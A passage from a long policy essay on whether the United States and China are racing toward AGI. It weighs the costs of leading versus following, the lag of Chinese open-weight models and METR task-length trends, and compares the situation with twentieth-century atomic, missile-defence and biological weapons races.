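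If there is a 90 percent chance that China will race when America does, racing has an expected payoff of 1.2 for America, and holding back has a higher one only if it lowers that chance below 60 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but the ranking of their payoffs. They also leave out the possibility that a catastrophe would be worse than defeat, which would strengthen the case for restraint. They take no position on what to do about a rival certain to race whatever happens, because they think no such rival exists.

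The best reply is that China could be a danger even if it isn't racing today. It has the engineers, the electricity and a growing chip industry, and could join the race late if its leaders changed their minds. Data centres and secure laboratories take years to build, so if the United States waited for clear evidence of a Chinese project, it might react too late. Amodei similarly argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In April 2026, Bessent put the lead at three to six months, which would allow only a short pause.

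The possibility that China will join the race late gives America a good reason to prepare, but a weaker reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, because a follower can copy or steal a rival's models. If so, a late Chinese start is a real danger, but America could also easily lose any lead it gained by racing. Guarding laboratories against theft, watching for signs of a Chinese project and keeping spare computing capacity would help whether or not China joined, and would give China less reason to join than a crash programme would.

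Amodei's rule also assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. If Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by copying American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the United States could slow down by more than its lead without falling behind.

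## Following closely behind as a reasonable response to doubt

A state that doubts that AGI is near and decisive can become a fast follower, a middle course between racing and standing still. It lets a rival pay to explore the frontier, then copies what works soon afterwards. Following costs much less than leading, and it makes sense for a government that thinks coming second would do little harm.

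### Why following is cheaper

A leader pays for its failed experiments as well as its successful ones. Suppose the leader tries seven approaches at 50 each, finds one that works, and spends 150 on the final training run, for a total of 500. A follower that knows which approach worked can skip the other six, so it would pay 200 at the leader's prices. If better chips and methods have halved those prices by then, it would pay 100.

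Followers can learn what worked from published papers, and even a bare announcement helps. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering became much better at mathematics, but it kept the method secret. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, 130 days later and published its method. Former employees can also pass on which experiments failed, which papers usually leave out. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented, so some of the people who know American methods best could take them to China.

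A follower can also build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. American companies do this too. According to CSIS, Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. CNAS calls this "adversarial distillation" when developers get access without permission, and thinks it lets Chinese companies make gains that their limited computing power would otherwise rule out.

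The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disputes that China's models depend on distillation. Moonshot credits its Kimi K3 model to new architecture, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying. This is decent evidence that Moonshot can do more than copy, but distillation may still have played a part, since Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved.

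### The gap in late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the most capable open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag from the first public closed model to reach the same score on an index of AI abilities. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The United States trails China among open models, and its best, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

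Other measures give longer lags. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. A developer can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the secret tests may better indicate how well a model handles unfamiliar work.

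The gap also depends heavily on when companies release their models. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its October launch, just behind the leader's 58. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New American models had come out in the meantime, though changes to the index may explain part of the increase.

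None of these figures exactly measures the gap between the two countries. They omit Chinese companies' closed models, which could make China look further behind than it is, and anything American laboratories have built but not released, which could make it look closer.

Chinese laboratories are behind, but there is little evidence that they are content to follow. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the real gap with America was between originality and imitation, and that China could not remain a follower forever. Moonshot's insistence on its own inventions suggests a similar ambition.

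It is even less clear whether Chinese laboratories expect to follow American companies on safety. A laboratory could reason that American companies will meet each new danger first and that it can then copy their solution. There seems to be little public evidence that Chinese laboratories reason this way, and the plan would be risky for a company that releases open weights, because it can't recall a model people have already downloaded. A company three months behind would have about that long to learn of a danger and fix it.

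### When it pays to follow

Suppose leading costs a state 500 and following costs 100. If the lead proves decisive, coming second costs another 5,000. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that a state which pays to lead never comes second. If p is the chance that the lead proves decisive, the expected costs are:

Leading: 500

Following: 100 + 5,000p

Following is better if p is below 400/5,000, or 8 percent.

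| | Chance that the lead is decisive | Cost of leading | Expected cost of following | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doubter** | 3% | 500 | 250 | Follow |
| **Believer** | 30% | 500 | 1,600 | Lead |

Both states reason correctly. They agree on the downsides of each choice, and if they agreed on p too, they would choose the same thing. So a believer that sees its rival following can't conclude that the rival is complacent or hiding something.

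Serious arguments support a low p. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages, but thinks they are easy to overstate and that the benefit of reaching AGI first is smaller than people assume. A follower may also be able to change course. If it could see a decisive lead coming and avoid half the loss, following would be the better choice for any p up to 16 percent.

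The cost of following matters just as much. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, and Tal Feldman argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that whether China races will depend partly on how it judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. If American companies guarded their methods so well that following cost 400, the threshold would fall to 2 percent, and the doubter at 3 percent should try to lead. Measures against copying could therefore push a doubter into the race, if it had the chips to compete.

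### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured that speed for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They rate tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for the best public models.

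A follower that is L months behind can therefore manage 2^(−L/3.6) of the leader's task length:

| Lag | Share of the leader's task length | Follower's task length when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **93 days** | 55% | 15 hours |
| **4 months** | 46% | 12.5 hours |
| **7 months** | 26% | 7 hours |
| **12 months** | 10% | 2.7 hours |

At seven months behind, the follower can complete tasks about a quarter as long as the leader's, a difference of 20 hours. After another 3.6 months, the leader is at 54 hours and the follower at 14, so the difference has doubled to 40 hours although the lag is still seven months. The follower's share also shrinks if progress speeds up. In early 2025, METR estimated that task length was doubling about every seven months, and at that rate a follower seven months behind would complete tasks half as long as the leader's, rather than a quarter.

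The shares in the table are more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, while the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task length aren't always equally hard for AI, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters less at today's longer task lengths, because the range where difficulty stays flat in Fithian's data is between 2 and 30 minutes.

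A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the leader's real progress is slower than the tests suggest, a follower loses less by being a few months behind.

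Whether following closely is reasonable also depends on what the follower wants the model for. A hospital that needs help with an hour of paperwork gains little from a model that can work alone for 27 hours. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market that rewards both open models, which sharply lower the cost of a task once they can do it, and the best closed models, which keep making more valuable tasks possible. A doubter can be satisfied with an open model, while a believer worries that the next valuable task will be AI research.

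### When following fails

Following closely behind works badly if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. If a leader keeps up twice the old pace for a year while its follower stays at the old one, a 3-month lead grows to 15 months, measured at the old pace. The follower can avoid this only if it can copy the research tools as well as the results.

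The outcome a follower should fear most is what RAND calls a "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead in AGI becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. The leader uses more capable AI, earns more from it and reinvests the gains in still better AI. A follower could copy each model a few months late and still fall further behind, because the leader would already have invested the earnings from those months in the next one.

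Analysts disagree about how close full recursive self-improvement is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to mean that it could be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation, with no clear bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious, agreeing that AI will soon automate AI research but treating the claim that progress will then keep accelerating as separate. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

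A shortage of computing power would not necessarily help a Chinese follower. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of AI computing power, and China had 15 percent, according to CFR. If computing power limits research, the leader slows down, but a follower with a fifth as much slows down more. Some methods might also work only in very large training runs, so a follower could understand a method but lack the computing power to use it.

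Secrecy can also make following fail. Nobody outside a company can distil a model that it keeps to itself. Anthropic made METR redact most of its most informative evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so the findings about self-feeding progress are among those a follower would find hardest to copy. Closed laboratories may also start improving their models continuously from users' feedback. A follower that can copy a model's answers still can't copy millions of users' reactions to them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) considers this kind of improvement the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate.

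Anthropic argues that chip smuggling and distillation allow China to trail so closely, and that stopping both could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company sells the models that its Chinese competitors allegedly copy, so it has an interest in this conclusion. If Anthropic is right and task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, Chinese models would handle tasks only a tenth to a hundredth as long as those American models could handle. A doubter who thinks a three-month lag hardly matters might still think a lag of 12 to 24 months does.

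### Whether using AI matters more than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers the best historical argument for following closely behind. In an interview with ChinaTalk and in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he connects the rise and fall of great powers to long-term productivity growth. General-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity only when many industries use them, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. The country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy therefore gains more than the one that invents it.

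Around 1900, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power partly by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding thinks it didn't because Americans used computers more widely.

On this theory, a state can let its rival reach each milestone first as long as it is better at applying the results. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so its emphasis on diffusion may be an attempt to fix a weakness rather than a sign of strength.

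Surveys don't settle which country is using AI more. CSIS compares three:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024** | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| **McKinsey, March 2025** | Use of AI overall | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| **Microsoft, November 2025** | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

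China is ahead in the first survey, level in the second and well behind in the third. Part of the disagreement between them comes from what each survey counted. An organisation can report using AI when only one department does, and even in the SAS survey the Americans were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. China's lower share in Microsoft's figures still amounts to about 150 million people, compared with 58 million Americans. For Ding's argument the share matters more than the total, because productivity depends on output per worker. All three surveys are also at least a year old, which is a long time when use is growing this quickly.

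Other evidence is just as mixed. China had more than 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, five times as many as the United States, while American companies were well ahead in adopting cloud computing. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge China to be level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, far ahead in connected devices, and far behind in digital applications and services. Which side gains more from diffusion could therefore depend on whether AI proves more useful in machines or in software.

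Ding's examples all spread slowly enough for a second-placed country to catch up, but AGI might not. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes sets out how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. Like Ding, Stokes doesn't think a breakthrough automatically brings dominance. But Stokes is willing to consider preventive strikes, and that would make no sense if only the slow spread of AI through the economy mattered.

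Ding's theory is about economic power over decades. A doubter who relies on it, or on the argument of Kapoor and his colleagues, has little protection against a rival's sudden advantage in hacking. A follower could protect itself better by combining diffusion with strong cyber defences and some frontier research of its own.

### Following from doubt or for lack of chips

China could be following closely behind because its leaders doubt that AGI is near or decisive, or because its companies can't get enough chips to lead. The journal American Affairs raises the same question, asking whether China is focusing on diffusion because it believes in that strategy or because it has settled for less than the frontier.

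The earlier calculation assumed that any state paying to lead would succeed. Suppose instead that China is so short of chips that paying 500 gives it only a 20 percent chance of coming first. Even a Chinese government that saw a 30 percent chance of a decisive lead would then expect to lose 1,700 by trying to lead and 1,600 by following, so it would follow, as a doubter would.

If new chips raised the believer's chance of coming first to 60 percent, its expected cost of trying to lead would fall to 1,100, and it should switch to that strategy. A doubter at 3 percent would still follow, since its expected cost would be 560 if it tried to lead and only 250 if it followed. As with spending, a state's behavior after the shortage eases is much more informative than its behavior during the shortage.

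If copying became harder, a doubter would accept a longer lag as long as its models were good enough for its factories and offices. A believer would treat a lag that grew from three months to twelve as an emergency, and would fund its own risky experiments instead of waiting for results to copy.

On the evidence so far, Chinese companies may be following because they lack chips, while the government lets them follow because it isn't convinced that coming second would be a disaster. 佘 notes that between late July and the arrival of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which favour speed and low cost over ability. That could reflect a choice to serve customers, but 佘 also describes the companies as short of computing power and money. Moonshot then tried to reach the frontier anyway, which suggests that it follows because it has to. Beijing's limits on imports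 of Nvidia chips suggest that the government is in less of a hurry.

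## Past weapons races in which the rivals disagreed about what would be decisive

A government that follows its rival at a distance is betting that the rival's lead won't be decisive. In the twentieth century, governments made similar bets about atomic bombs, missile defence and biological weapons. Historians have since read files and interviewed people on both sides, so they can compare what each government believed with what its rival thought it believed.

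### Germany and the Allies, 1939 to 1945

Two German chemists published the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and the German army began a uranium project that September. Werner Heisenberg, its leading physicist, told senior research officials in February 1942 that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force" (*A Lecture on Bomb Physics*). He added that a reactor could make a second explosive, now called plutonium, that would be easier to extract.

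German officials knew that a bomb would be enormously powerful but doubted that anyone could build one in time. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, Germany saw no need for a wonder weapon while it was winning quickly. After the Soviet counterattack in the winter of 1941–42, the army asked its scientists for the first time when they could deliver a bomb. They replied that it was possible in principle but would take huge resources and could not be ready soon. The army decided to keep the work at laboratory scale. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard much the same from Heisenberg in June 1942 and did not pursue it further.

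*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts Germany's wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks and the cost of the V-2 rocket at 2 billion, two hundred times as much. A government that could pay for the V-2 could have paid for a serious attempt at a bomb, though perhaps not a successful one. Popp, de Klerk and Reed think a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible if an aggressive project had begun by mid-1940. At that time Germany had just defeated France, and a bomb seemed unnecessary.

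German officials also lacked a convincing explanation of how a bomb would work. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had written one for the British government in a few days in the spring of 1940. Popp and colleagues think the lack of a similar German explanation was the greatest obstacle to a bomb programme there. Historians still argue about how hard the German scientists tried, but they broadly agree that the state never started a large programme.

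Heisenberg gave a more flattering account in a 1967 conversation that appears in Ermenc, *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*. He said that he and his colleagues asked Speer for little money because they didn't want an order to build a bomb. He had obvious reasons to remember it that way. He also recalled thinking there was an even chance that the Americans would reach the same conclusion as the Germans and leave bombs until after the war.

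The German scientists thought they were ahead. Wellerstein (2013) finds in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that they expected the Allies to be desperate to buy their reactor research after the war. In early 1945 somebody in Germany sent a list of questions about heavy water and uranium to an agent in America whom the FBI controlled. Nothing in the questions suggested that the sender knew the United States was already running giant reactors that used graphite instead of heavy water. When Heisenberg, by then a prisoner in England, heard about Hiroshima, he first guessed that "some dilettante in America" had made a false claim.

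The Allies made the opposite mistake. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, assumed that Germany's best scientists had the full support of their government and industry. "Any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous," he recalled, as quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In August 1943 his committee warned that Germany might get a usable bomb first and that America might suffer the first atomic attacks.

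Some of the evidence against a German bomb project came from published research. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Peierls studied the German literature in Britain and found no sign of a crash programme. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from the fact that Heisenberg had found time to publish a book on cosmic rays. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov made the reverse inference about the United States, taking the absence of American papers on fission as a sign of a secret project.

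But open papers could also be meant to mislead. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, studied a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a point essential to the American programme. He warned that the ignorance might be "deliberate" or "feigned". As Popp and colleagues say, no prudent intelligence officer would have treated such papers as proof that Germany had no serious programme.

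Better proof that Germany had no atomic bomb came in late 1944, when the Alsos Mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the armies into Europe, examined captured German documents. In a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Groves's biographer Stan Norris dates the general's certainty to the end of November or the beginning of December, and adds that Groves tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working.

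### Why the Manhattan Project went on

By the time the Allies learned that Germany wasn't racing, the project had other purposes, most obviously the war with Japan. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) shows that senior planners discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. They preferred to drop the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because they thought the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, was amazed to hear of this discussion five decades later. He had thought Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

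Officials also had to justify the cost. At times the project used more of the government's highest priority ratings for supplies than all other programmes combined. One War Department official joked that if it succeeded, Congress wouldn't investigate it, and if it failed, Congress wouldn't investigate anything else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that failure would bring relentless criticism. If the project had ended because Germany had no bomb, these officials would have had to explain spending about $2 billion without producing one.

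The scientists had their own reasons to stay. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, later saying he did so because there was no German bomb to deter. According to *Rotblat Account*, the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the Pacific or feared for their careers, and most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown, however, argues that the British pushed out Rotblat, a Polish citizen, during a diplomatic quarrel over foreign scientists.

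Rotblat also recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If Rotblat remembered correctly, the head of the Manhattan Project already saw the Soviet Union, rather than Germany, as the main rival before he knew how far Germany's bomb program had progressed.

Starting the Manhattan Project in 1942 was easier to defend than its later critics sometimes allow. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) calls the fear of a Nazi bomb mistaken, but says the scientists were right to call for a sprint, given how little they knew. It estimates that the project took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944, and argues that better intelligence could have freed much of that for other war production and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine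 the Manhattan Project without the German uranium project and credible reports about it, or a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima.

### The Soviet Union, 1942 to 1949

The Soviet Union had better information about the American bomb than Germany did, but made little use of it for three years. In September 1941, a Soviet spy in London reported that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who went on to Los Alamos, later supplied a sketch of the American design and the planned date of the first test. In September 1942, Stalin allowed nuclear research to resume to determine whether a bomb was feasible, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*.

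Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) summarises David Holloway's account of the Soviet bomb project in his book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, used the stolen reports to steer his colleagues towards promising ideas without telling them their source. He thought the work was going too slowly. Stalin and Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, knew a great deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency, even when the Americans were about to test a bomb.

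One Soviet intelligence officer's explanation was that Beria suspected the enemy of trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. The Independent's review of Holloway's book quotes Beria threatening to put his intelligence advisers "in the cellar" if their reports turned out to be disinformation. More reports of the same kind could do little to persuade him, because a well-run deception would have produced them too.

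Even a Soviet leader who fully believed the spies might have moved slowly on the bomb in 1943. The New York Review of Books points out that Soviet physicists had no heavy water for one kind of reactor and far too little uranium for the other. The country was also fighting for its survival.

Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee to run the bomb project as a top industrial priority. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Kurchatov. By 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet programme, many of them prisoners. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, although the best estimates are that its designers could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen secrets.

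Stalin's response to Hiroshima is the clearest case of a demonstration persuading a doubter. His spies had already told him what the bomb was and roughly when it would be ready, so the bombing added little technical information. But it proved that their reports were true and showed what the weapon could do to a city and to the balance of power. By then, the war in Europe had ended, which freed workers and money, and Soviet teams had found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Those changes made a crash programme possible, but they don't explain why Stalin ordered one within a fortnight of the bombing.

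Some people at the time thought that telling Stalin about the bomb earlier might have prevented a race. Holloway thinks it probably wouldn't have, because Stalin was worried that only America had the bomb, and the obvious solution was to build his own. An honest warning might have convinced him sooner that the bomb mattered without making him more willing to accept limits.

Each side then misread the other. Stalin expected the Americans to threaten him with the bomb, so he took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that he wasn't afraid. His stubbornness helped convince Western governments that the Soviet Union was expanding, and they formed NATO. The American monopoly was less useful than either side had expected. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, as Stalin knew from Fuchs, and its officials never worked out a clear plan for using them to win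 concessions.

### Missile defence, 1967 to 1987

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about missile defence twice, and switched sides between the two disputes. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought such a system would fail because an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. He also thought the Soviet system would make the United States build more missiles to be sure of getting through.

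McNamara put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Kosygin saw interceptors as a way to save Soviet lives, while McNamara saw them as a threat to deterrence, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

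Simple arithmetic supports McNamara's argument. Suppose a city has 100 interceptors that never miss. If an attacker fires 100 missiles with one warhead each, none get through. If each missile carries three warheads, 200 warheads get through, without the attacker building any more missiles. The United States began deploying missiles with three warheads in 1970. It had justified them partly as a response to a suspected Soviet missile defence, the "Tallinn line", which turned out to be an anti-aircraft system.

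Nobody changed their mind at Glassboro. Three months later, under pressure at home, McNamara announced a small American missile defence, which he said was meant to defend against China. Soviet opinion shifted over the next five years, as engineers struggled to make the Moscow system work against multiple warheads and decoys. Soviet leaders also had to consider that America might build a better system than theirs. Historians disagree about how much McNamara's arguments contributed to the shift. A government that fears losing a race to build interceptors has reason to limit them whether or not it accepts his theory.

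In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. They cut this to one site each in 1974. But both sides kept competing in offensive weapons and added thousands of warheads over the following decade.

The second disagreement began in March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme intended to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This time the American president believed in the technology, though many American physicists did not. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused Washington of trying to disarm his country. Soviet scientists under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov studied the plan and concluded that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based shield for much less than the shield would cost to build. Soviet missiles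 could carry decoys or burn their fuel faster, which would leave lasers less time to hit them, and the Soviet Union could attack the shield's satellites.

Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), which draws on official Soviet documents from these years, finds that the Soviet Union quickly identified ways to avoid copying the American programme and concentrated on advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons. But the sceptics only partly won the debate. In 1985 the leadership also approved a large package of research on space weapons and missile defence, much of which the arms industry had wanted anyway. A government that doubts a rival's programme can still spend a lot in response when its own weapons designers benefit from that programme.

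SDI also hindered arms control, though the United States never built the shield that Reagan described. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if America kept SDI in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed. Four months later Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and the two leaders signed one in December 1987. Podvig's documents suggest that SDI delayed agreement and that progress came when Moscow worried about it less, although Reagan's admirers often say that it forced the Soviet Union to negotiate.

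### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. His advisers saw little military value in them for a country that already had nuclear weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the wrong people. They are also cheap, so poorer countries might have learned from an American programme how to threaten the United States. The advisers still considered the weapons dangerous, since American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an aircraft could spread germs across a very large area.

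The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government became more interested in biological weapons just as the American government lost interest. In their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce a new generation of weapons. By 1974 the government had created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

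Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A real American renunciation of biological weapons looked much the same from Moscow as a fake one, because laboratories that had made weapons could move on to defensive or medical research in the same buildings. The FBI may have added to the suspicion. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported that it had used double agents to feed the Soviets false hints of a continuing secret programme. It is unclear whether those hints influenced the Soviet decision, which some scientists also supported because they wanted money for modern biology.

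Washington made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much Moscow wanted biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but knew little about the size of the programme until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop.

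Biological weapons seem to have brought Moscow very little. A secret weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads. The American sceptics may therefore have been right that biological weapons had little value, but wrong to assume that the Soviet Union would give them up.

### How the four cases compare with AI

| Case | Convinced side | Doubting side | Main mistake about the rival | What ended the disagreement | What followed |
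|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb, 1939–45** | The Allies | Germany, which thought a bomb would take too long | The Allies thought Germany was racing; German scientists thought they were ahead | Captured papers in 1944, then Hiroshima | The Allied project continued against Japan |
| **Atomic bomb, 1942–49** | The United States | The Soviet Union, which suspected a trick | Beria thought accurate reports might be bait | Hiroshima | A crash programme and a Soviet bomb in four years |
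| **Missile defence, 1967–87** | The Soviet Union in 1967, Reagan in 1983 | McNamara in 1967, Soviet scientists after 1983 | Washington mistook an air defence for a missile defence; Moscow feared that SDI would disarm it | Technical trouble and cheap countermeasures | The ABM Treaty, and later a Soviet decision not to copy SDI |
| **Biological weapons, 1969–92** | The Soviet Union | The United States | Moscow thought America was cheating; Washington didn't see how far Moscow had gone | No agreement was reached; a defector exposed the programme | Two decades of secret expansion under a treaty |

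In 1942, German officials accepted that an atomic bomb could be powerful but didn't expect one soon enough to change their plans. Chinese officials are usually described as seeing AGI in a similar way. The American parallel is closer, because today's advocates of racing reason, as Groves did, that it would be dangerous to assume the rival is making anything less than a full effort. But Groves was fighting a war and knew almost nothing about Germany's work, whereas American companies can download Chinese models and test them the same day.

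Some Chinese analysts share Beria's kind of suspicion and treat American talk of AGI as a sales pitch or a trap. AI might not produce anything as unmistakable as Hiroshima to change their minds. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and so tempt others into pursuing abilities that may be unattainable. A Chinese leader could watch an American system do months of research and still wonder how much of it was staged.

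Stalin also had time to catch up, because a handful of bombs did not give America control over him. A government that doubts AGI and waits for a demonstration might have much less time. At the doubling rate that METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 10,000-fold in four years, the time between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test. That extrapolation is not a forecast, but a government that took four years to respond would be in far more trouble than the Soviet Union was.

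As the missile defence case shows, a government that doubts its rival's project can look for a cheap way to counter it instead of racing or following. The closest equivalents for AI are sabotage, strong cyber defences and nuclear forces that can survive an attack. Velikhov's group could estimate the cost of defeating SDI because it understood the physics of rockets and lasers. Nobody can make such an estimate for a superintelligence that might invent its own methods, so a government that relies on cheap countermeasures to AI can be much less sure they will work.

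Of these weapons races, the biological one is most like AI in its equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and the same data centre can run a shopping assistant or train a dangerous model. The large radars needed for missile defence, by contrast, are hard to mistake for civilian equipment. The comparison is weaker on scale, because the most advanced AI needs huge amounts of electricity and scarce chips, and a germ laboratory needs neither.

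AI also differs from all four technologies in that it earns money before it could become decisive. An atomic bomb has no use until it works, so Germany could shelve the idea and spend the money on rockets. China has commercial reasons to keep improving AI whatever its leaders think about AGI. If they came to believe AGI would be decisive, they would start with trained engineers, working data centres and models a few months behind the best, while Kurchatov began with a small laboratory and hardly any uranium. China could therefore join a race faster than Stalin did, although its shortage of chips would slow it down, as the uranium shortage slowed Kurchatov.

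Commercial revenue would also make the American effort harder to stop. By 1944, the war with Japan, sunk costs and fear of Congress were keeping the Manhattan Project going. An American AI company would have customers, lenders and shareholders to satisfy too. Proof that China was not racing would remove one reason to hurry, but revenue from the data centres would remain a reason to continue.

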